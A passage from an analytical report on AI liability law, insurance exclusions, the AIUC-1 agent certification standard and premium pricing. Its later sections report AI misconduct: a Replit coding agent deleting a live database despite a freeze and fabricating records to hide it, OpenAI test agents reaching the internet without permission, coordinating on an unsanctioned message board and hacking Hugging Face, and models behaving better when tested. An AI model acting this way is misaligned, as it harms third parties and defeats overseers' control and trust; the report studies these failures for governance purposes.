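| January–February 2026 | SB 243 takes effect; Garcia settles | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages and withdraws GPT-4o from its consumer app |
| June–October 2026 | Florida sues OpenAI (June), then eight more states (October) | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens (August) |

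The suits probably had some influence, since OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raines sued. But the timing doesn't show that OpenAI acted because it feared paying damages. National newspapers covered both Garcia and Raine as soon as the families sued, so the bad publicity arrived with the suits, and the Raines themselves attribute the controls to public backlash. OpenAI had also made some changes before any of these suits against it, including adding break reminders and, in April 2025, withdrawing an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o.

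Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors is the most substantial change, since it meant giving up part of its audience. The ban came five months after Conway's ruling, when the company faced a real prospect of trial. It also came the day after senators proposed such a ban and 16 days after Governor Newsom signed SB 243. That law requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing suicidal content and to remind minors regularly that they are talking to a machine. Unlike SB 53, it lets injured users sue, for at least $1,000 per violation. In explaining the ban, Character.AI mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

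Meta is a rough comparison, because no bereaved family had brought a similar suit against it over a chatbot. In August 2025, after Reuters reported on its lenient chatbot rules, Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm with teenagers. This suggests that publicity and political pressure can be enough to make a company change its chatbots. The suits against other companies may still have contributed indirectly, because they had already drawn press attention to teenagers' use of chatbots.

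Not all of OpenAI's later changes made ChatGPT more cautious. In October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Altman announced that OpenAI would relax its mental health restrictions in most cases, saying it had mitigated the serious problems. The Raines also complain that OpenAI never restored the refusal rule. They could use some of the later safety improvements as evidence in court. California bars such evidence as proof of negligence, to avoid discouraging repairs, but its courts allow it in strict liability claims.

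### Why identified users have the easiest claims

These cases suit tort law unusually well. Each involves a particular victim with a physical injury, a known product, and a dated record of almost everything the chatbot wrote to them. The victim was also a customer, so the company can hardly deny owing them a duty of care. By contrast, if a model's advice slightly worsened the mental health of a million people, few could prove that it had affected them, and the law gives little protection against purely emotional harm.

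Claims are harder to win the less directly the plaintiff is connected to the chatbot conversation. The families of people killed by a ChatGPT user have a clear injury but must answer OpenAI's argument that another person's crime caused it. Institutions that bear indirect costs may have no claim. According to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*, a California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against social media companies over children's mental health.

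Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety. They don't have to prove what caused any one death to win that claim. They also allege a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

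Catastrophic harm is the hardest case for tort law, which normally waits for an injury, because a disaster could leave more victims than any developer could compensate. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that one of the states' demands is to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. If a court agreed, its injunction would impose an alignment requirement before any loss of control had occurred. A court seems unlikely to agree, because judges usually fit an injunction to the violation proved, and misleading parents about a chatbot is very different from building a self-improving model.

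## AI exclusions in business liability policies

If a jury awards damages in one of the chatbot lawsuits, the company will ask its insurers to pay, and the insurers may have to interpret policies written without AI in mind. A general liability policy covers bodily injury without listing every possible cause, so if a chatbot's advice injures somebody, the insurer has no obvious ground for refusing the claim. Cover that exists only because a policy neither names nor excludes AI losses is called *silent cover*.

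The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurance covers is silent, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. AIUC, the AI insurance start-up, gives the same figure in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, so the two estimates may share an origin. Nobody can measure the proportion precisely. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and concluded that insurers collect little data on how their policyholders use AI, as CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recounts. (CSIS is a Washington think tank.)

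Buyers can't rely on silent cover, where a policy neither expressly covers nor excludes AI risks. An insurer might argue that harm from a deliberately deployed AI system is not an accident, or that a chatbot's advice is a professional service, which many general liability policies exclude. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) finds that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave companies exposed to significant harms from AI. Silent cover is also a problem for insurers, who may owe money for a risk they never priced.

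### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers build their policies from standard forms that the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, publishes. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional *endorsements*, pages that change a policy's terms, for generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces them:

- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" from a general liability policy. The last category includes defamation and false statements about a rival's goods.
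- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from products and completed operations cover, which companies can buy separately to insure against harm from goods they have sold or work they have finished.

Each endorsement applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which ISO defines as a model that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses". The definition plainly includes chatbots and coding agents. An insurer might argue that "responses" also includes the output of a model that only ranks job applicants.

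"Arising out of" is a broad phrase in insurance law, so an exclusion can apply even if the AI system is not the only cause of the harm. Jones Day's *A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) notes that courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve unclear wording in favour of cover, which may help policyholders. The law firm advises clients to negotiate the phrase out of their policies, or at least to exempt incidental uses of AI. As of July 2026, no leading court case had tested the new exclusions.

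### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a broad AI exclusion for directors and officers (D&O), errors and omissions (E&O) and fiduciary policies, the last of which cover the people who run employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* prints the full text. The exclusion removes coverage for claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, so a plaintiff's allegation could be enough to trigger it even if the company used no AI. Its definition of AI extends beyond generative models to any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions.

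Other clauses apply directly to alignment requirements. Berkley excludes claims over breaches of any legal duty concerning the "containment" of AI, over violations of AI laws, and over a company's own statements about AI. If a frontier developer had this wording in its directors and officers (D&O) policy and shareholders sued its directors for ignoring its safety framework, the insurer could refuse to pay.

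Suppose a hardware chain's chatbot tells a customer to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner. It also falsely claims that the manufacturer of a safer cleaner has recalled that product. The customer follows the advice, and the gas damages her lungs. She and the manufacturer both sue the chain. Shareholders sue the directors, who had claimed publicly that the chain tested the chatbot for dangerous advice. The table adds the exclusions one at a time, each to the policies it was designed for.

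| Wording | Customer's injury claim | Manufacturer's claim over the false recall | Shareholders' claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI wording | General liability policy probably pays | General liability policy probably pays | D&O policy probably pays |
| CG 40 47 | Excluded | Excluded | No effect |
| CG 40 48 | No effect | Excluded | No effect |
| CG 35 08 | Excluded if the claim falls under separate products cover | No effect | No effect |
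| Berkley's exclusion | No effect, because it is not for general liability policies | No effect, for the same reason | Excluded |

A chain with both CG 40 47 and Berkley's exclusion would have no cover for any of the three claims.

### Permission to exclude and actual use

The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI losses. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. These figures cover requests to regulators, and an insurer need not put an approved exclusion in any policy. AIG and Chubb both have the option of using an exclusion. AIG told regulators that claims from generative AI would probably increase, but it has no current plans to use its exclusion. It adopts ISO's forms automatically, which its spokesman called a common practice.

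There is less evidence on actual policies. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The law firm Haynes Boone quotes an exclusion from a real policy that applies to claims "in any way involving" the policyholder's use of generative AI. *What construction companies should know*, by the broker Gallagher, reports that CG 40 47 is beginning to appear in general liability policies. *Most carriers are silent on AI* (Rosanes, 2026) still found no clear standard in September. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability and E&O policies. None of these sources gives the share of policies that contain an AI exclusion.

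CSIS also relies on a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, as evidence that insurers are retreating from AI risks. The table compares 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This is weak evidence of a retreat, because most risks are covered by only one or two types of policy, whether or not AI is involved. D&O insurance, for example, is not meant to pay for a factory fire. The association published the table in October 2025, before ISO's exclusions took effect.

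### Why correlated losses frighten insurers

Insurers can handle large losses if they don't all arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies with $10 million limits, and each has a 1% chance a year of a claim for the full amount. If the claims are independent, the insurer should expect ten a year, costing $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $31 million. Claims would exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years.

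Now suppose all 1,000 policyholders use the same model, and it fails once a century on average, harming every one of them. Average claims are still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. Most real cases lie between these extremes. If *n* is the number of policies, *p* the chance of a claim, *L* the limit and *ρ* the correlation between any two policies, the standard deviation of total claims is

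*L* × √[*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)]

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the standard deviation, to about $104 million, and a correlation of 1 raises it to about $995 million.

Correlation between claims makes insurance more expensive even when average claims stay the same. The insurer in the second case needs access to about $10 billion in case the model fails. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them $800 million a year, or $800,000 per policy. Expected claims add only $100,000 per policy, but few companies would pay the $900,000 total.

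Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims from one AI provider's mistake, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Thousands of companies use the same few models, though a defect that ruins a medical chatbot may not affect a coding agent built on the same model. No one knows how correlated their failures would be.

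### How much cover developers can buy

Insurers offer frontier developers little *capacity*, which is the amount of money they are willing to put at risk. Munich Re sells a policy that covers errors by AI models, with limits of up to $50 million. CSIS puts the highest limits on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million per company.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have confirmed how much AI cover it has. In October 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the policy, reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. No comparable figure for Anthropic seems to be public. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, five times OpenAI's reported cover, and CSIS says the money comes from the company's own funds. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo sells AI insurance, told reporters that the biggest developers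 would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone offered it. Some in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses.

Both developers have reportedly considered setting up a *captive*, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. A captive can set money aside and buy some protection from other insurers, but its owner still bears any loss those insurers don't cover.

Developers also use contracts to limit what they owe business customers. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hardware chain paid $60,000 for its chatbot's model and settled with the injured customer for $5 million, it could recover at most $60,000 from OpenAI under those terms. If the chain's general liability policy included CG 40 47, the chain would pay the rest itself. The injured customer never agreed to the cap, so she could still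 sue OpenAI directly.

### Insurers against Marsh

Insurers argue that AI exclusions let them keep selling ordinary cover. Lam told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters might "just walk away from the risk". Underwriters can't easily see which models a company uses or how it supervises them, so they struggle to charge careless companies more. They also lack a reliable figure for a typical loss. CSIS's examples range from C$812, which Air Canada owed after its chatbot misinformed a passenger, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

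Insurers also point to the growth in AI-related lawsuits, which by one tally rose 978% between 2021 and 2025. This is a weaker argument for excluding AI from general liability cover, because the increase started from a small base and many of the suits concern patents, copyright, discrimination or misleading investors, which general liability policies mostly don't cover.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, opposes broad AI exclusions. In an October 2026 letter to leading insurers, Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, called excluding AI risks a "backward step" that would increase uncertainty and disputes. He warned that if an insurer imposed AI exclusions, Marsh would recommend that clients consider other insurers. He accepted that AI agents and autonomous decision-making create some new exposures, which brokers, insurers and clients would have to manage together.

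Studer's main argument is that AI will become impossible to separate from the other causes of a loss, according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. If a warehouse manager follows an AI-written schedule and a tired driver hits someone, an insurer could try to turn an ordinary accident claim into an argument about AI. Insurers may also be unable to prove that AI played any part in a cyberattack, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said there had been "very limited claim activity to date".

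Marsh represents companies that buy insurance, so it has a commercial interest in broad cover. But the think tank RAND also warned, in a 2026 report quoted by Hindustan Times, that AI losses do not fit neatly into existing types of insurance and could cause disputes over cover. RAND described a mismatch between companies' rapid adoption of AI and a fragmented insurance market.

Marsh has the stronger case on everyday losses, because a chatbot's bad advice about cleaning products is much like an employee's, and an insurer can spread such risks across many policyholders. Insurers have the stronger case on failures of a shared model, but they could exclude only losses in which one model's failure harms many policyholders at once. ISO's wording excludes both kinds of loss. Verisk is considering further optional exclusions, including one for AI agents.

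### Does an exclusion make anyone safer?

CSIS describes insurers as "regulating by withdrawal". An exclusion is not an alignment requirement, because it sets no standard that a company can meet to get its cover back. A company that tests its chatbot thoroughly loses the same cover as one that doesn't test at all. Exclusions could still make companies more careful, because they would have to pay for harm their AI causes themselves.

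Suppose the hardware chain could spend $30,000 a year on testing its chatbot, which would cut the yearly chance of a $5 million injury claim from 2% to 1%. The testing would reduce expected harm by $50,000 a year. The outcome depends on the chain's insurance and its wealth:

- With silent cover, the insurer pays the claim and doesn't ask about chatbots when it sets the premium. The chain has little financial reason to test.
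- With an exclusion and ample assets, the chain would bear the whole $5 million, so testing is worth its cost.
- With an exclusion and only $1 million in assets, the chain can't lose more than $1 million. Testing saves it $10,000 a year, which is less than the cost, and an injured customer would go without most of her compensation.

In Trout's terms, silent cover creates moral hazard without a regulatory effect to offset it, so removing it could reduce harm. But an exclusion can do this only if companies can pay damages and know about the exclusion. Lucas reports that most brokers' clients haven't checked their cover. Some companies may respond by using less AI, which would prevent some accidents but also lose the benefits of using it.

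An insurer's power to refuse claims might put some pressure on AI developers' executives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that this power could strengthen a voluntary industry agreement on AI controls. If a company's staff reported a safety problem internally under the agreement, its insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny directors and officers (D&O) cover. Executives would then have a reason to fix the problem, but also a reason to discourage staff from reporting it.

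No study appears to have measured whether companies test or supervise AI more carefully after losing cover for it. Law firms advise clients to list their uses of AI and improve their internal controls before renewing a policy, but this does not show that clients do so. Even if they do, the reason could be lawsuits, new laws or publicity about rogue agents rather than the exclusions.

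## The AIUC-1 standard and insurance written for AI agents

*Affirmative cover* is insurance that names AI losses and agrees to pay for them. Unlike an exclusion, it can reward testing, because the insurer can make a good result a condition of the policy. The best-documented attempt to do this for AI agents relies on AIUC-1, a standard that the start-up AIUC launched in 2025. In February 2026, ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents for customer service and sales, became the first company with a policy based on the standard, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*, reports that Lovable became the first certified platform for coding agents that August.

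The July 2026 report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes in detail how such insurance could work. Its lead author is Cristian Trout of AIUC, and its more than 30 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, the broker Aon, and the insurers QBE and Generali. Much of the report recommends what insurers should do, so current policies may differ.

### What AIUC-1 requires

LatticeFlow AI's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* restates the January 2026 version of the standard as 49 controls, covering privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. Several of them are alignment requirements that a company accepts by contract:

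- Control B006 requires a company to restrict its agent's access and actions to those that fit the agent's context and declared objectives.
- D003 requires safeguards against unsafe tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. They must prevent unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope.
- D004 requires outside testers to check those tool calls at least every three months.
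- C009 requires a way for people to intervene when the agent's output is harmful or wrong.
- E015 requires logs of what the agent did.

Suppose a furniture retailer rents a model from a frontier developer and builds an agent that answers customers' questions and can refund up to $200 per order. A customer writes, falsely, that a manager has approved a $5,000 refund. Under D003, the retailer needs a safeguard that blocks the payment even if the model tries to make it, but does not have to show that the model itself is hard to fool.

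AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, outside tests for false and harmful output must be no more than three months apart.

### How four standards treat false output

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares AIUC-1 with three alternatives. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers how a company manages AI. The AI Risk Management Framework comes from NIST, the US government's standards institute, and STAR for AI comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The table shows how each handles *hallucination*, a model's tendency to state false things as fact.

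| Standard | Treatment of false output | Consequence for the company | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Prescribes safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources | Must pass outside tests to get a certificate | Every quarter |
| NIST framework | Names the problem ("confabulation") and recommends safeguards | None, because the framework is voluntary and has no certificate | Every few years |
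| STAR for AI | Has no specific control, but a general one on checking output applies | Must test reliability, with no set score to reach | Unknown |
| ISO 42001 | Does not mention it, though a general control on verification applies | Must define and document its own checks, with no set score to reach | Probably every five years |

AIUC employees wrote part of this comparison. The disclosure lists three of them as authors, but the title page lists four. Other contributors reviewed the comparison for accuracy but took no position on which standard is better. The comparison also lists AIUC-1's disadvantages: it is more rigid and burdensome than the other standards, and its requirements keep changing.

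Comparing the standards on false output favours AIUC-1, which has controls written specifically for that failure. Comparing how well they govern a company's whole use of AI might favour ISO 42001, which applies to every kind of machine learning. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model. The most detailed standard may not carry the most weight in court, since *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that American judges will look to NIST's framework.

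### From application to policy

The retailer's application would begin with its revenue, sector and customers. The underwriter would then ask whether the agent acts or only recommends, how closely people supervise it, and whether it works with other agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also suggests checking whether the person in charge of AI risk can explain basic precautions such as the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted input, seeing private data, and communicating externally or making important internal changes. The retailer's agent has all three, since it reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and replies to them. The underwriter would want to know what stops a malicious message from making the agent reveal another customer's address.

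To get an AIUC-1 certificate, the retailer would first work with AIUC to fix any gaps in its policies and technical safeguards. AIUC would then test the agent, and an independent auditor would review the evidence and decide whether the retailer met the standard. Schellman, which carries out these audits, describes the steps in that order and says it acts as an assessor, not a consultant.

ElevenLabs' certification involved more than 5,000 simulated scenarios, which AIUC modelled on documented failures. TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1* reports that AI helps to run and analyse the tests, but people make the final check. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* distinguishes three ways of testing a particular agent:

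- A *performance evaluation* measures how often the agent fails in the conditions it will normally meet.
- *Red teaming* is a deliberate attempt to make the agent fail. It helps an insurer estimate how bad a failure could be.
- *Chaos testing* introduces a fault, for example by corrupting one agent in a group, to see whether the others contain the damage or spread it.

Tests also need to include long conversations, because a model may refuse reliably at the first message but less reliably by the tenth, as OpenAI's self-harm scores for GPT-4o suggested.

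ZDNet Korea's *AI 실수하면 보상"…일레븐랩스, 에이전트용 보험 운영* (2026) reports that cover under the ElevenLabs scheme requires an individual audit and certification. The certificate lasts 12 months, and technical checks take place at least every three months. The premium depends on the type of agent and is separate from the cost of certification.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends two rounds of auditing, with time in between to fix problems. A company that doesn't fix them could pay a higher premium or lose its coverage at renewal. If it lets its certificate lapse, the insurer might also have grounds to refuse a claim.

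Quarterly tests are expensive, so the longer-term plan is for model providers to send insurers data on how policyholders use their models, much as some car insurers track driving. The data could show which model version an agent runs on, which tools it calls, and how often the provider's filters block it. If the retailer's agent began advising customers on loans, the insurer could see the change and adjust the premium.

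### What happens after a loss

Suppose the agent falsely promises 100 customers that the retailer will buy back their sofas at full price after five years, and the retailer has to pay each of them $5,000 in compensation. The insurer's technical team would first help stop the agent from repeating the promise. A claims adjuster would then use the logs to work out whether the error came from the underlying model, the retailer's own data or the instructions the retailer gave the agent.

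Whether the insurer pays could depend on what caused the false promise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that policies exclude failures of the underlying model, including hallucinations, to limit correlated losses. The adjuster might test the model on the customers' questions without the retailer's software. If the model produced the same false promise, the exclusion would probably apply.

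That recommendation would remove much of the cover a buyer wants. AIUC advertises the ElevenLabs cover as suitable for an agent that gives a customer incorrect information, and such errors often start in the underlying model. A buyer would need to check whether the policy excludes errors that start there. An insurer could instead keep the cover and cap what it pays when one model's failure affects many policyholders. This would limit correlated losses without making every claim a dispute over which company's software was at fault.

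The policy must also specify whether the retailer has one claim or 100. With a deductible of $10,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing on 100 separate claims of $5,000 each, but would pay $490,000 on a single claim of $500,000 if the policy limit was high enough. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore suggests that policies state whether similar false statements caused by one bad dataset count as a single loss.

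### Turning test results into a premium

The report proposes a schematic formula for the price:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × correlated-loss loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of one per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next two terms adjust for the agent's design and the industry it works in, and the loading adds a charge for correlated losses.

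This simplified example uses invented numbers and omits those three adjustments. It uses a target *loss ratio*, the share of premiums that an insurer expects to pay out in claims. At 60%, the remaining 40% pays for expenses, capital and profit. Suppose the retailer's agent handles a million conversations a year and fails in one out of 10,000. One failure in 100 leads to a claim, and the average claim costs $40,000.

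- Failures: 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 100 a year
- Claims: 100 × 1/100 = 1 a year
- Expected loss: 1 × $40,000 = $40,000
- Premium: $40,000 ÷ 0.60 ≈ $67,000

If better safeguards halved the failure rate, the premium would fall to about $33,000. The retailer would save money by buying such safeguards if they cost less than $33,000 a year.

The least certain of these numbers is the share of failures that lead to claims. Testers can count an agent's failures, and insurers can estimate the cost of a claim from similar human errors, such as an employee's defamatory statement or bad financial advice. But a test can't show how many customers will notice a false answer, rely on it, lose money and demand compensation. That depends on the customers, the law and the retailer's willingness to settle complaints itself. The table shows how much this share matters.

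| Share of failures that lead to claims | Premium with 1 failure in 10,000 conversations | Premium with 1 failure in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $6,700 | $3,300 |
| 1 in 100 | $67,000 | $33,000 |
| 1 in 20 | $333,000 | $167,000 |

Halving the failure rate halves the premium, while plausible guesses about claims change it by a factor of 50. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards prevent costly failures as often as trivial ones. If they stopped the agent from giving wrong opening hours but not from inventing refund promises, failures might fall by half while claims barely changed.

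### Can test scores replace claims history?

Insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, which are scarce for AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that test scores can help make up for this and may have advantages over loss records. Test scores describe a particular agent, whereas an industry average would treat two agents built on the same model alike even if one had far better safeguards. Test scores also describe the agent as it is now, while loss records soon go out of date because, according to the report, the length of tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

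However, rare failures are hard to measure. An agent that fails one test in 10,000 has a 61% chance of passing all of 5,000 tests. An agent that fails six in 10,000 still has a 5% chance of passing them all, although at that rate the retailer's premium should be $400,000. AIUC's tests are also mostly adversarial and cover many kinds of failure, so they can't directly measure the failure rate in ordinary conversations. At one failure in 10,000, the retailer would need about a million realistic conversations to observe 100 failures. Only software could grade that many, and a grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 1,000 would add about 1,000 false alarms to the 100 real failures.

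*Changing models.* A test result applies only to the version of the model tested. If the model's developer released an update the day after a quarterly test, the retailer's agent could handle about 250,000 conversations before the next test. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, about 25 of those conversations would fail, but if the update raised the rate to one in 1,000, about 250 would. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, lists unexpected changes by providers among the risks of AI, and AIUC agreed in a submission to the board. An insurance policy could require a new test whenever the model changes, but this would work only if the developer told its customers about the change.

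A model might also behave better when it recognises a test. If the retailer's agent failed once in 10,000 test conversations but once in 2,000 real ones, the insurer would charge $67,000 for a risk that should cost $333,000. Unlike the EU's code of practice, LatticeFlow AI's list of AIUC-1 controls doesn't specifically address this problem, although it requires tests for deceptive output. The problem is probably small for ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong delivery date, and more serious for an agent that tries to get around its restrictions. An insurer could check for the problem by comparing test results with a sample of the agent's logs from real use.

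The most important limitation of AIUC-1 is that it certifies the safeguards around a deployed agent, not the alignment of the underlying model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes how a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after a user had told it to freeze all changes, then made up about 4,000 records to cover up the deletion. Restricting the agent's access could have prevented the deletion whatever the model was inclined to do, which is a strength of this approach. The fabrication is harder to prevent this way, because a coding agent needs permission to write data to do its job.

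A company certified under AIUC-1 usually can't retrain the model its agent uses. Its supplier checks under the standard cover the model provider's data handling, security and legal compliance, but not whether the model deceives people or resists control. Insurance for agents can therefore influence a frontier developer only indirectly. If cover for agents built on one model cost 20% more than cover for agents built on a rival's, customers would have a reason to switch, which would give the developer a reason to investigate the difference. But if policies exclude failures of the underlying model, its alignment has much less effect on the premium.

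For now, test scores seem more useful for ranking agents than for setting the overall level of premiums. An insurer can offer a discount to a retailer whose agent fails half as often as a competitor's in the same tests. It still needs claims data to learn whether the starting price should be $7,000 or $300,000. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a successful scoring system in property insurance, where the Insurance Services Office rates towns' fire services and insurers charge less where the scores are better. But that system descends from one written in 1915, so insurers have had a century of fires to check the scores against.

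### AIUC's several roles

*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the certificate to SOC 2, a common audit report on how software companies protect data. It notes that much depends on how AIUC governs the scheme. AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The applicant chooses the auditor and the scope of the audit, so a company could certify its customer-service agent and leave out a riskier one that makes payments.

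Weil wants assessors to pay for their own mistakes. AIUC comes closer to this than an ordinary auditor does, because a lenient certificate could lead to claims on the policies it sells. But outside insurers back those policies, and AIUC charges separately for certification. Its incentive to certify strictly therefore depends on how much of each loss it bears itself. If it bears little, the pressure to be strict has to come from the outside insurers, which could withdraw after heavy losses.

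AIUC also has ties to the developers whose models its customers use. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in the company, and AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work at Anthropic. These ties would be awkward if AIUC had to decide whether agents built on Anthropic's models should cost more to insure, though they do not show that it favours Anthropic.

### The products on sale

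The highest advertised limits are $50 million. AIUC claims its policies cover losses up to that amount with the backing of "the world's most trusted insurers", according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Munich Re's policy has the same maximum. According to 양's *AI가 사고친 것도 보상”… AI 전용 보험 시대 열렸다*, Munich Re bases the rate on a measured probability that the customer's generative AI will make errors, and the policy pays for the policyholder's own financial losses.

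Armilla, a Canadian company, sells a separate liability policy for AI. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd's-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) puts the policy's limit at $25 million per organisation and says it covers autonomous agents. If the furniture retailer's agent paid out $200,000 in refunds that customers were not owed, the retailer would need cover for its own loss, such as Munich Re's. It would need liability cover, such as Armilla's, if the agent's bad advice harmed a customer who then sued.

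Other insurers add AI coverage to existing policies or sell to smaller businesses. AXA offers an extension to its cyber insurance that covers tampering with a generative model's data, regulatory breaches and copyright disputes. According to InsureYourAgent, an anonymous website, Munich Re's subsidiary HSB launched AI liability insurance for small and medium-sized businesses in March 2026 and sells it through other insurers. Testudo also sells AI insurance.

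*Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls current policies expensive and often narrow, and estimates that the largest business users will need 10 to 100 times current coverage limits. According to the paper, insurers could offer a single company billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. Catastrophes would still require special arrangements, including government help.

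### Whether the insurance has changed anyone's conduct

AIUC helps companies close gaps before the certification audit, but it is less clear what they have changed. AIUC presents ElevenLabs' results as proof that its product was already robust, not as the result of particular repairs. Stan describes Lovable's certificate as one of three launches aimed at procurement by large companies. If Lovable tightened its controls to get the certificate, its customers' demands may explain the change better than the insurance does.

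The reports on the ElevenLabs policy from February and March 2026 give no figures on claims paid or refused, but the policy was only a few weeks old at the time. If later figures showed that certified agents caused fewer losses than uncertified ones, the standard might have made them safer, or more careful companies might have applied first. Comparing the same agents before and after certification would be more convincing, provided that the underlying model had not changed.

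## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of liability and cover

AIUC-1 covers agents that companies have already deployed. In July 2026, agents did serious damage while OpenAI was still testing them. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure how well several models could hack. The agents reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were looking for answers to the test. Over several days they took control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained a limited amount of private data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the agents coordinated the hack on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned.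 About 1,200 agents used it, according to Greenblatt's summary. Nobody had told the agents to attack another company, and the attack did not improve their scores. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

### Why negligence may not cover the loss

Hugging Face would have strong evidence of carelessness. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 5 July the security team responded to an outage the agents had caused, but by OpenAI's account the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The team closed the gaps it had found, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several such signs and failed to act on them.

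Some precautions would also have taken little effort. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board during the breach. OpenAI could have left out those tasks or given the agents a way to give up. OpenAI also states in its technical report that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. OpenAI (2026) explained in July that it had deliberately left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability. That is a good reason not to block a model's attacks on a test target, but a monitor that only alerted staff need not have interfered with the measurement.

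Most of the evidence about the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI. It asked the outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If Hugging Face sued, it could demand the internal messages from May and June.

Hugging Face's harder problem is that negligence law seldom compensates for purely financial loss, and the company's main costs were probably staff time, investigators and repairs. In 2019 California's supreme court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income if the leak had not injured anyone there or damaged their property. Hugging Face would have to argue that the agents damaged property, perhaps by corrupting data, or persuade a court to make an exception.

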